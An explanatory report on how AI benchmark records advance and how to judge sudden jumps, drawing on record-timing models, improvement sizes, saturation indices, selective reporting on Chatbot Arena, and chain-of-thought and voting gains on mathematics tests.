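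The waits have a heavy tail. The chance of a wait of $w$ attempts falls roughly as $w^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ between 2 and 3, so a wait twice as long is four to eight times rarer. Long waits are still common enough that most attempts fall within a few long plateaus. Independent draws also give such a tail, with $\gamma=2$, so long plateaus alone don't contradict the simple theory.

The number of records does contradict it. After $n$ attempts there are more records than the roughly $\ln n$ that independent draws would produce, but fewer than there would be if every attempt had the same chance of setting a record.

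Records also cluster. The longer a task has gone without a record, the longer the next one tends to take. This makes the total number of records hard to predict, because its standard deviation grows about as fast as its average. With independent draws, a task that averaged 20 records would have a standard deviation of at most 4.5.

Some of this clustering could come from differences between tasks. If some tasks are easier to improve on than others, the easy ones will have short waits before and after any given attempt, and the hard ones will have long waits, even if no record influences the next.

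Yin and Wang explain all three regularities with a model in which a solution consists of many components, each with its own score. Some attempts are fresh starts, which redraw every component at random. The others are refinements, which keep the best solution so far and redraw one component until it improves. After each success, refinement moves on to a component that has been refined less, where further gains come more easily.

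If the last record fell $q$ attempts ago, the chance of waiting at least $w$ more is approximately

$$P(W\ge w)\approx\frac{n}{n+w}\times\frac{q}{q+w}$$

The first factor is the chance that no fresh start beats the record, given by the same formula as for independent draws. The second is the chance that no refinement succeeds. Suppose a benchmark has had 100 attempts. If the last record was set 10 attempts ago, the chance of 40 more attempts without a new record is 14%. If it was set 50 attempts ago, the chance is 40%. Independent draws would give 71% in both cases.

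In the long run the number of records in this model grows in proportion to

$$\frac{n}{\ln n}$$

The number of records grows about 6.7-fold between 100 and 1,000 attempts. It would grow 1.4-fold if the attempts were independent draws, and 10-fold if each had the same chance of setting a record. As long as some attempts are refinements, the mix of fresh starts and refinements changes the number of records but not the form of this growth.

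It is thus normal for a benchmark to go a year without a new record and then have four in a month. The timing needs no special cause, though each record still has its own. On an AI leaderboard, a new model might act as a fresh start and a better prompt as a refinement, but the data don't show which attempts are which. A burst therefore doesn't show whether models became more capable or people learned to use them better.

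Publication can set off a burst. Yin and Wang compared phases of programming contests in which everyone could see the leading solution with phases in which entrants kept their solutions hidden. The open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records over the same length of time. In closed data-science contests, the current record holder kept breaking records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell roughly as $1/n$. Yin and Wang expect faster record-setting in AI where developers publish their methods, but they tested this prediction only on contests.

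The evidence for AI is also limited. Kaggle's data-science contests supply 85% of all the attempts, while AI supplies about 0.15%, with an average of 27 algorithms per task. Histories this short can't confirm the $n/\ln n$ law, because between 10 and 27 attempts it is almost identical to $n^{0.64}$. A bigger problem is that many failures go unreported, because researchers seldom publish a method that scores below the existing record, whereas contests log every entry. If half the attempts are missing and most of those failed, records will seem more frequent per attempt than they are.

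Berdahl and colleagues also found that many technological and biological records cluster less than records in sport and games. They measured the waits between records in calendar time, so their result doesn't directly contradict Yin and Wang's, but it is a reason to doubt that records are equally bursty in calendar time in every field.

### How large the improvements are

Yin and Wang's regularities concern the timing of new records, so they don't show whether a large jump is unusual. Erdil and Sevilla studied the sizes of 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks that Papers with Code had listed by November 2021. They measured each improvement in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of correct answers to errors. A rise of one unit multiplies that ratio by about 2.7, which takes a score from 50% to 73%, or from 80% to 92%.

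They then modelled the size $D_t$ of a benchmark's $t$-th improvement as a power of $t$:

$$D_t\approx A\,t^{\beta},\qquad \beta\approx-0.57$$

The typical value of $A$ is about 0.21. For a benchmark with a record of 80%, a typical first improvement would raise the record to about 83%, and a typical tenth improvement to about 81%.

Individual improvements vary widely around this trend, and about 95% of them should fall between one-seventh and seven times the typical size. Erdil and Sevilla estimate that at most about one in 50 improvements is ten times as large as recent ones. Even a jump that large can be a modest gain in score. If it were a benchmark's tenth improvement, it would raise the record from 80% to about 88%.

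Even a rate as low as one in 50 produces many jumps across a whole field, about 31 in 1,552 improvements. Anyone who picks a benchmark because its record has just jumped should allow for the hundreds they didn't pick.

Erdil and Sevilla tested the model by holding back the final improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicting its size from the earlier ones. The average error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no improvement. This is a useful gain, but the test covers only the size of improvements that happened, not their timing. A model in which improvements shrink exponentially did almost as well, and the data were too noisy to choose between the two.

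The noise is largely due to the short histories of AI benchmarks. Erdil and Sevilla had therefore first worked out their method on speedrunning, in which people compete to finish a computer game as fast as possible. Speedrunning records are public, plentiful and all measured in time. Erdil and Sevilla used 1,731 world records from 25 categories (each a game with a particular set of rules), with at least 50 records in each category.

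Speedrunning records also improved by shrinking steps that followed a power law, with an exponent of about −0.93 over the first 50 records. The method predicted the record eight weeks ahead with an error of 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for assuming no change. But a few categories showed trend breaks, in which slow progress suddenly became fast, though none clearly had more than one. Erdil and Sevilla left trend breaks out of the model because they had so few examples. The model therefore doesn't forecast the events that would matter most to someone worried about a sudden change in AI.

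The exponents also suggest how close a record is to its limit. If $\beta$ is below −1, the steps shrink so fast that their sum is finite and the record approaches a fixed limit, while if $\beta$ is above −1, the sum grows without bound. The benchmarks' exponent of −0.57 therefore showed no sign of a ceiling below a perfect score, and Erdil and Sevilla concluded that AI benchmarks were generally far from saturation. They expected progress to slow near a ceiling, however, because most tests contain some errors that no model can avoid.

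### Jumps measured in years

Another way to judge a jump is by how long the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Katja Grace and colleagues applied this method to the history of technology in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and is now 800. At the earlier rate, the rise of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the new value arrived 95 years early, which they call a discontinuity of 95 years.

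They called a discontinuity moderate if it put progress 10 to 100 years ahead of the trend, large if it was further ahead, and robust if it clearly broke with a well-established trend. They found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years in 38 trends. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events. Nuclear weapons, for instance, put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of its trend. On average, 1.4% of new data points in a trend were large, robust discontinuities.

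This rate is a loose upper bound for similar technologies, because Grace and colleagues chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. The two AI cases were the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate of AlexNet, the neural network whose 2012 victory in an image-recognition contest helped to start the deep-learning boom. Neither showed a jump of even ten years' progress. AlexNet's result held on all three scales used, but only two years of earlier contests were available to define the trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that no argument it has examined justifies expecting large discontinuities in AI more often than the "extremely low base rate for all technologies", but it calls the question open.

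Measuring discontinuities in years of earlier progress works poorly for benchmark scores, however. If a score rises by 10 percentage points a year, a ten-year discontinuity would require a jump of 100 points, which is impossible once the score is above zero. In a fast-moving field, a jump can surprise everyone and still equal only two or three years of progress. The number of discontinuities also depends on how one extends the earlier trend. The tonnage of Royal Navy ships has eleven discontinuities if one treats earlier progress as linear or exponential, and none if one treats it as faster than exponential.

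Safety planners nevertheless use the low base rate to argue that general AI ability will grow roughly in step with computing power, data and research effort. If so, developers can prepare for abilities somewhat beyond today's, rather than for arbitrarily capable systems, and correct their precautions as they go. The argument is compatible with occasional jumps on narrow tasks, and with very fast progress in calendar time if AI takes over much of the research.

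Elicitation is harder to fit into this argument, because a better harness could cause a jump in what users can get a model to do, even with almost no change in computing power or data.

### When scores stop separating models

Scores on many benchmarks have moved closer to their ceilings since Erdil and Sevilla collected their data. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score that seems attainable.

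Their index compares the gap between the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best $s_5$ with the uncertainty in that gap:

$$R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{m}}},\qquad S=e^{-R^2}$$

Here $m$ is an effective number of questions, which they set to the square root of the actual number so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. $S$ runs from 0 to 1, and values near 1 mean that the top five are practically tied. By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated (0.7 or more), including 14 at 0.9 or more.

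These counts depend heavily on the square root. If the best model scores 92% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 88%, the index is 0.84, which is high. Using all 400 questions in the calculation instead of their square root, 20, would lower it to 0.03. When Akhtar and colleagues tried this change on their own data, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands. The ranking of benchmarks from least to most saturated changed much less, so it is more trustworthy than the figure of 29.

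Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, but the trend was not statistically significant. Among benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released in the past two years. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of the formula, in which more questions shrink the uncertainty. Private test sets did not seem to protect against saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had them, which is too few to be sure.

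The distinction between saturation and stagnation is the most useful part for someone watching records. No large jump is possible if the top models are tied near the ceiling, but if they are tied at 30%, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model or harness could still raise the record sharply. The index doesn't distinguish these situations because it uses the best score so far as its estimate of the ceiling, so one has to look at the scores themselves. A faulty test can also keep every model's score low. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, rejected some correct solutions.

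### Gaps in the lists

Papers with Code recorded only part of this history. To estimate its coverage, Ott and colleagues chose 20 benchmarks at random, collected the 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them, and read a sample of 365. Fourteen of these reported a new record, which implies about 291 such papers among the 7,595. Papers with Code had 95, about a third. Because the estimate is based on only 14 papers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to three-fifths.

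Missing records make progress look jumpier. Suppose a record rises by two points six times, and the website lists only the third and sixth rises. The chart will show two jumps of six points, with longer plateaus. This affects both the waits that Yin and Wang measured and the improvements that Erdil and Sevilla measured.

The lists also mix different causes of progress, since a new model and a better way of running an old one each appear as one more score. Applying the same-harness check or the backfill check would require rerunning the systems. The histories alone can show that a jump of a given size is rare, but not how often such jumps come from elicitation.

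Most of the data also come from a time when developers usually trained or adapted a model for each task. Erdil and Sevilla's data end a year before the release of ChatGPT. Papers with Code shut down in July 2025, according to Coursera.

In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) used the research group Epoch AI's archive of scores to follow eight leading AI developers on 20 benchmarks between 2023 and 2026. A typical developer took between 2.5 and 3.3 months to improve on its own previous best, depending on the kind of ability tested. Some waits were much longer, which is why OpenAI's average was 4.4 months although its median was 2.6.

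These figures are for each developer's own best score, not the record across all developers. They also leave out cases where a developer improved its score fewer than twice, which removes some of the longest plateaus. Dave and colleagues excluded two earlier versions of the ARC-AGI benchmark because frequent resubmissions would have obscured the timing of major model releases. That timing matters more for general-purpose models than it did for the older, specialised ones, because a single release can now raise the record on a dozen benchmarks on the same day, and those jumps are closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve.

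## Chatbot Arena in 2025: entering many versions and keeping the best

Companies that announce a benchmark record rarely say how many attempts they made first. In early 2025, outsiders made a partial count for Chatbot Arena and attributed at least 27 unreleased models to one company.

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare AI models. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Researchers from UC Berkeley and other universities, working under the name LMSYS, launched it in 2023. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. Willison (2025) noted in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that billions of dollars of investment had come to depend partly on its scores.

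### From votes to ratings

Ranking models by their share of wins would reward those that happened to meet weak opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each model $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ and assumes that the chance of a win depends only on the difference between two strengths:

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta_j-\beta_i}}$$

A program finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable, then converts them to a scale like the one for chess ratings, $R=1000+(400/\ln 10)\,\beta$. In terms of ratings, the formula becomes

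$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

For a model rated 1300 against one rated 1200, the exponent is −0.25, ten raised to that power is 0.562, and the chance of winning is 1/1.562, or 64%. A lead of 50 points gives 57%, and a lead of 10 points gives 51.4%, which few users would notice.

Ratings also contain noise, because each one rests on a limited number of votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, derive the standard error for a model that has received $n$ votes against equally strong opponents:

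$$\sigma\approx\frac{347.4}{\sqrt n}$$

That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. The usual 95% margin is about twice as wide.

### Llama 4 in second place and in thirty-second

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it reported an LMArena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. That version ranked second. Meta released a different version of Maverick to the public, which ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

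LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, in which its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoji. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that this was a customised model "to optimize for human preference", and it promised to tighten its own policies. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed the models' uneven quality on services that were still adjusting their software. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

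Both versions of Maverick answered through the same website and faced the same kind of voters, so comparing them comes close to a same-harness check. The comparison suggests that Meta's customisation was the main source of the higher rank. Longer and better-formatted answers explain only part of the lead. LMArena's style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, moved the experimental version from second place to fifth. Without a backfill check, which would customise an older Llama model in the same way, we can't tell whether Meta could have reached second place months earlier.

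### Counting the private entries

LMArena lets companies test unreleased models under code names. To count these models, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025. They asked each model who it was and attributed each unlisted model to the company it named. They found 27 from Meta on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images. They found none from academic laboratories.

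This method is imperfect because a model's answer about its origin can be wrong. Some of LMArena's own test systems answered that they were ChatGPT because they passed questions on to other companies' models. The count also covers only three months. More importantly, Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores, so they couldn't show that Meta chose the experimental Maverick because it had scored best.

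Singh and colleagues suspect that the practice is older. In November 2024 a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th and another Google model on the 21st. The researchers think one company is unlikely to top the table twice in a week unless it is testing several versions at once. That seems plausible, though frequent updates to one model could produce the same pattern.

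Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they say the treatment of Cohere's models prompted the study.

### How much of the gain is luck

Suppose a company enters 27 equally good versions and publishes only the highest rating. If the rating errors are normally distributed, the published rating will be about 2.0 standard errors above the true value on average. That is 22 points if each version has received 1,000 votes, and 13 points if each has received 3,000. An error of 13 points is enough to predict a 52% win rate against an equally good opponent, instead of 50%.

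Real versions differ in quality, however, and selection then also finds better ones. If the versions' true ratings have a standard deviation of $\tau$ and the vote noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the best of 27 scores will exceed the average version's rating by about

$$2.0\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

On average, a fraction $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of that lead is real, and the rest is luck. With 3,000 votes per version, the split is as follows:

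| Spread of true ratings, $\tau$ | Lead of the best score | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 5 points | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| 20 points | 42 | 38 | 4 |

When the versions differ more in quality, the total gain is larger but less of it is luck. Singh and colleagues simulated versions with an average rating of 1200 and found that choosing the best of 20 raised the rating by about 50 points. If the scores are normally distributed, a gain that large requires a standard deviation of about 27 points. If each version had 3,000 votes, only about 3 of the 50 points would be luck, and the rest would come from the differences in quality that the simulation assumed.

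Singh and colleagues nevertheless call the whole gain a selection bias, and say that it doesn't vanish even with unlimited votes. Whether that is right depends on what the rating is supposed to measure. Suppose company A's versions average 1200 with a spread of 20 points, while company B's average 1225. A tests 27 and publishes the best, which scores about 1242 and has a true rating of about 1238. B enters one typical version at 1225. The leaderboard correctly ranks A's published model above B's, because voters prefer it. But that doesn't show that A is better at building models, because B could have gained just as much by testing 27 versions of its own.

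Singh and colleagues also tried multiple entries on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them.

The error margins on all four ratings were roughly 20 to 30 points. If those are 95% margins, the 17-point gap between the identical copies is about 1.1 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The 38-point gap between the different versions is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects some real difference, although a single pair gives little information about its size.

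In these results, one place near those ratings was a difference of less than four points, so 13 points of luck could move a model up three or four places. Luck of that size can't plausibly explain the thirty places between the two Mavericks.

### Training on the Arena's questions

Private testing also gives a company data, because the company sees the questions that visitors ask its models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received a combined 29.7%.

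These questions are useful for training because visitors often repeat them. In a sample that reached Cohere, 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with the same amount of training, changing only the share of Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena questions. GPT-4o chose between each answer and one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge.

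| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's much-quoted 112% gain is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%. On the Bradley-Terry scale, that increase would move a model from about 205 points behind its opponent to level with it. MMLU scores fell slightly, so whatever the model had learned didn't improve its general knowledge.

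This is the paper's most important result for interpreting jumps, because the starting model stayed the same and a short round of training more than doubled its score on ArenaHard. The result doesn't show how many points the same training would add on the live site. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard has a 98.6% correlation with Arena rankings, but that correlation describes models in general and could be weaker for a model trained on Arena questions.

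### LMArena's objections

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of these findings. It rejects a claim that private testing could add more than 100 points, arguing that the simulation behind the claim used an arbitrary spread. The revised *Leaderboard Illusion* paper puts the gain at 50 points for 20 versions and adds a separate calculation for identical versions.

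LMArena estimates the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. For the same case, the revised paper's formula for identical versions gives 17.7 points. That formula multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, where $N$ is the number of versions, which overstates the average maximum when $N$ is this small. The exact average for 50 equal versions is 2.25 standard errors, or about 14 points, so the two sides roughly agree on how much luck alone adds. They disagree mainly about the gain from versions that really differ. LMArena regards that gain as a benefit of testing and argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model.

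LMArena also objects that the identical copies had overlapping error margins, and that ArenaHard, which uses no human votes, is not the Arena. Both points are correct. It also says the paper understates the share of open models, which LMArena puts at 40.9%, against the 8.8% it attributes to the paper. The figures differ mostly because the lower one covers only fully open-source models. Adding those with downloadable weights brings the paper's own total to 38.6%.

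The two sides also disagree about whether private testing was an "unstated policy". A policy that LMSYS (2024) published in March of that year described anonymous tests of unreleased models, with results shared privately with the company. But LMArena promised in its reply that a future version would explicitly allow multiple variants, which suggests that the existing one did not. LMArena later added this provision to its *Chatbot Arena Policy*.

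### Rule changes since 2025

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every private score and to cap the number of private versions, suggesting three at a time. The site has done neither. Under Arena's newest policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site still allows several versions with no stated limit and reports the results privately.

Other rules are stricter. A company that offers a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model, and Arena removes the entry if the two differ. This rule would have ruled out a repeat of the Maverick episode by that route. Arena also keeps a public list of models it has retired from battles, another change requested in the paper. The April 2026 policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let companies choose a system prompt (standing instructions that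 the model receives before each conversation), but the newest policy omits this provision.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a new weighting of votes in July 2025 widened the error margins and produced more ties. Since September 2025, Arena has also labelled a score "preliminary" if the model was tested anonymously, until the model has collected enough votes after release. LMArena had originally planned to apply the label only to companies that had tested more than ten models in parallel.

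Fresh votes remove the luck because nobody used them to choose the model. How quickly they remove it depends on whether the site keeps the old votes. If it pools them with the new ones, 13 points of luck from 3,000 private votes shrink to about 8 after 2,000 fresh votes and about 3 after 9,000. If it discards them, the bias disappears at once, though the error margin is wider at first. In July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, so it is able to restart a count.

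Fresh votes don't remove the advantage of a model that a company has tuned to voters' tastes, because new voters tend to like the same things. Detecting this advantage requires a different kind of test, such as the MMLU comparison.

### Why a top score is usually too high

The same bias affects benchmarks with right and wrong answers. In *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, Møllersen and Holsbø (2023) point out that researchers treat the highest reported score as the state of the art, although it is a biased estimate. They attribute the bias to multiplicity, the effect of repeated tries that raised the top score among twenty equal models from 60% to about 66% on the invented chemistry test.

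The bias doesn't require the methods to be equally good. Let $p_k$ be the true accuracy of method $k$, $\hat p_k$ its score on the test, and $w$ the method with the highest score. Then

$$E[p_w]\le\max_k p_k\le E\big[\max_k\hat p_k\big]$$

where $E$ stands for the average over many repetitions. The inequality on the left holds because the winner is sometimes not the best method. The one on the right holds because the best method's own score is correct on average, and the top score is never lower than that.

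Suppose two methods have true accuracies of 80% and 78%, and each answers its own random sample of 400 questions. The weaker method scores higher about a quarter of the time. The winning score averages 80.4%, while the winner's true accuracy averages 79.5%. Testing the winner once on fresh questions removes this bias, because its new score will equal its true accuracy on average. The bias returns if researchers test many methods on the fresh questions and again keep the best.

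In practice, reusing a test set has often done less harm than this reasoning suggests. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had been using for about a decade. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet set, which they concluded was probably because the new images were slightly harder. But the gains models had made on the old set were even larger on the new one, and they should have been smaller if reuse had created the apparent progress. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined more than a hundred Kaggle contests, in which entrants could check their scores repeatedly before a final test on unseen data. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting, meaning improvement on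 the reused data that didn't carry over to the final test.

One likely reason is that models facing the same questions make many of the same mistakes, so their scores tend to move together. If the errors in the scores of equally good models have a correlation of $\rho$, the gain from luck when picking the best is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. These findings concern people who tuned their methods against a test whose answers they could not train on. They are much less reassuring about language models, whose training data may include the test.

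## Mathematics tests: large gains from unchanged models in 2022 and 2025

Researchers have twice raised a model's score on mathematics tests several-fold without changing its weights. In 2022 they had a model write out its reasoning on grade-school word problems, and in 2025 they had one check and repair its own Olympiad proofs.

### Writing out the steps

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked a language model how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The prompt included a similar problem followed by only its answer, and the model likewise gave only an answer, 27, which was wrong. The researchers then added the working to the solved problem, explaining that Roger starts with 5 tennis balls, two cans of three make 6 more, and 5 + 6 = 11. With this prompt, the model worked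 out that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gave the right answer.

This is chain-of-thought prompting. A model writes one token at a time and reads what it has already written, so it can use the result of one step in the next. If it answers directly, it has to finish the whole calculation before it writes anything.

Wei and colleagues wrote eight solved examples and tried them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, scored 17.9% when it answered directly and 56.9% when it wrote out a chain of thought first. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so the margin of error is below three points and chance can't explain the 39-point gain.

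To test whether the eight worked solutions had taught the model something new, the researchers varied the examples for another Google model, LaMDA. It scored 6.5% with direct answers and 14.3% when the examples gave a chain of thought before each answer. It scored 6.1% when the same reasoning came after the answer, and 6.4% when the reasoning was replaced with a row of dots, which gives the model extra computation but no content. If the examples had worked by teaching mathematics, the reasoning should have helped in either position.

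The researchers also made few attempts, since they say they didn't tune their main examples. Two colleagues who wrote their own versions got 15.5% and 17.6%, and examples drawn at random from GSM8K's training questions gave about 12.6%. Prompts mattered much more on some other tasks. Two of the researchers failed to write a chain of thought that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that let the model do it perfectly.

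*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) reports large gains with no examples, from adding only the words "Let's think step by step". OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, went from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems that take several steps, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Five words can't contain a method for solving word problems, so this is a very clear case of latent ability. The phrase doesn't help everywhere. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, PaLM scored 63.1% both with and without it.

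### Voting among forty answers

A model that picks its words with some randomness can solve the same problem in many different ways. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had PaLM produce 40 chains of thought for each question and took the most common final answer. That raised its GSM8K score from 56.5% to 74.4%. (The starting figure differs slightly from the 56.9% above because the two papers report separate runs.)

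The two papers on prompting and the one on voting together give PaLM's score under six conditions:

| PaLM 540B on GSM8K | Direct answer | One chain of thought | Vote over 40 chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No solved examples | 12.5% | 43.0% | 70.1% |
| Eight solved examples | 17.9% | 56.9% | 74.4% |

The weights are the same in every cell. With voting, the five-word instruction comes within about four points of the handwritten examples. Voting needs no answer key, so users can get these gains too, using about forty times the compute of a single answer.

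It can work even when most of the individual answers are wrong. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, explains, this happens when the right answers agree with each other and the wrong ones scatter. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) derives a guarantee. Let $p_1$ be the chance that a single answer is right, let $p_2,\dots,p_K$ be the chances of the various wrong answers, and let $N$ be the number of answers. If $p_1$ is larger than each of the others, then

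$$P(\text{vote is wrong})\le e^{-N d_2^2}+e^{-N d_3^2}+\dots+e^{-N d_K^2}$$

where $d_k$ is the gap between the square roots of $p_1$ and $p_k$.

Suppose a model gets a question right 30% of the time, and its errors are spread evenly over 14 wrong answers at 5% each. The formula guarantees that a vote over 40 answers is right at least 79% of the time, and a vote over 100 at least 99.9% of the time.

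The textbook also states that accuracy keeps improving as the number of answers grows. This is true of the average over a benchmark like GSM8K, but not of questions where the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one. If the right answer has a 30% chance and one wrong answer has 40%, a vote over 1,000 answers will almost always be wrong. With enough answers, voting raises a score to the share of questions on which the right answer is already the model's most common one, without improving the model's mathematical ability.

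### Which models could have set the record

Using a single chain of thought raised PaLM's GSM8K score by 39 points, but this was only two points above the previous record. That record was 55%, set by a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on such problems and combined with a second model trained to check its answers. Voting among the answers from several chains raised the record further, taking PaLM to 74.4% and OpenAI's code-davinci-002 to 78.0%.

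The backfill check shows that the methods alone were not enough. With both chains of thought and voting, LaMDA reached 27.7% and OpenAI's older code-davinci-001 reached 23.4%, both far below the existing record. Size also made a large difference within a single family of models. Wei and colleagues ran three sizes of PaLM both ways:

| PaLM on GSM8K | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
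| 8 billion parameters | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The smallest models wrote fluent chains of thought that made no sense, and their scores fell. This pattern is one reason chain-of-thought prompting appears on lists of emergent abilities.

The score rises by 47.3 points from the middle model with direct answers to the largest model with chains of thought. Changing only the model adds 8.3 points and changing only the prompt adds 20.3, while the other 18.7 appear only when the two changes are combined. For the smallest model, changing only the prompt adds nothing. Even complete data on one family of models therefore doesn't give a single figure for how much of the gain came from elicitation.

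PaLM's ability also can't have been latent for long, because chain-of-thought prompting was public before PaLM was, and Google reported a chain-of-thought score in the paper that introduced the model. Researchers had instead overlooked how badly direct answers understated the abilities of large models in general.

### The MATH forecast

MATH is a set of about 12,000 competition problems for school students. Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group created it, ran a forecasting contest in August 2021 with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. The best score on MATH at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by 30 June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. In his review, *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt wrote that he had found even the forecasters' longer-range predictions surprisingly high. Samotsvety, a forecasting group he paid for a separate estimate, had put the chance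 of a score above 50% by 2026 at only about one in four.

The 50.3% came from Google's Minerva, which Google announced on the day the forecasts came due. If Google had announced it a day later, the best published score would still have been 6.9%, going by the list in Google's paper, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. When a record stays flat and then jumps, a forecast for a fixed date is very sensitive to timing. MATH was also the most extreme of the four benchmarks in the contest. Progress was faster than expected on two of the others and slower on the third.

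Unlike the GSM8K results for PaLM, Minerva's score did involve new training. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, started from PaLM and trained it further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. They then used majority voting, with 64 answers per problem for the largest model on MATH. Their results, with the PaLM vote that they quote from Wang and colleagues, are:

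| 540-billion-parameter model | PaLM, one answer | PaLM, vote | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8.8% | not reported | 33.6% | 50.3% |
| GSM8K | 56.5% | 74.4% | 58.8% | 78.5% |

On MATH, the record rose by 43.4 points. PaLM without further training would have raised it by 1.9 points, the training added 24.8, and voting added 16.7. This split depends on the order in which the steps are counted, because voting might have added a different amount to PaLM. Voting added 11.3 points to the 8-billion-parameter Minerva, which scored 14.1% with one answer. If PaLM had gained about as much, it would have reached 20%, still far below the largest Minerva's score with one answer, so most of the jump came from the training.

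On GSM8K, further training alone added 2.3 points, voting alone added 17.9, and using both added 1.8 more than the sum of those gains. The same two changes to PaLM therefore produced mostly new ability on MATH but mostly elicitation on GSM8K. This is probably because grade-school problems need little mathematics that PaLM hadn't already learned, whereas MATH needs a good deal.

The old MATH record was also low because few people had tried to raise it. When Lewkowycz and colleagues ran OpenAI's public davinci-002 under their own conditions, it scored 19.1% with one answer per problem, nearly three times the published record. A reader commented on Steinhardt's review that, with so few models and methods tried, forecasters should have allowed for a much wider range of outcomes. The reader cited LAMBADA, a word-prediction test on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its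 release.

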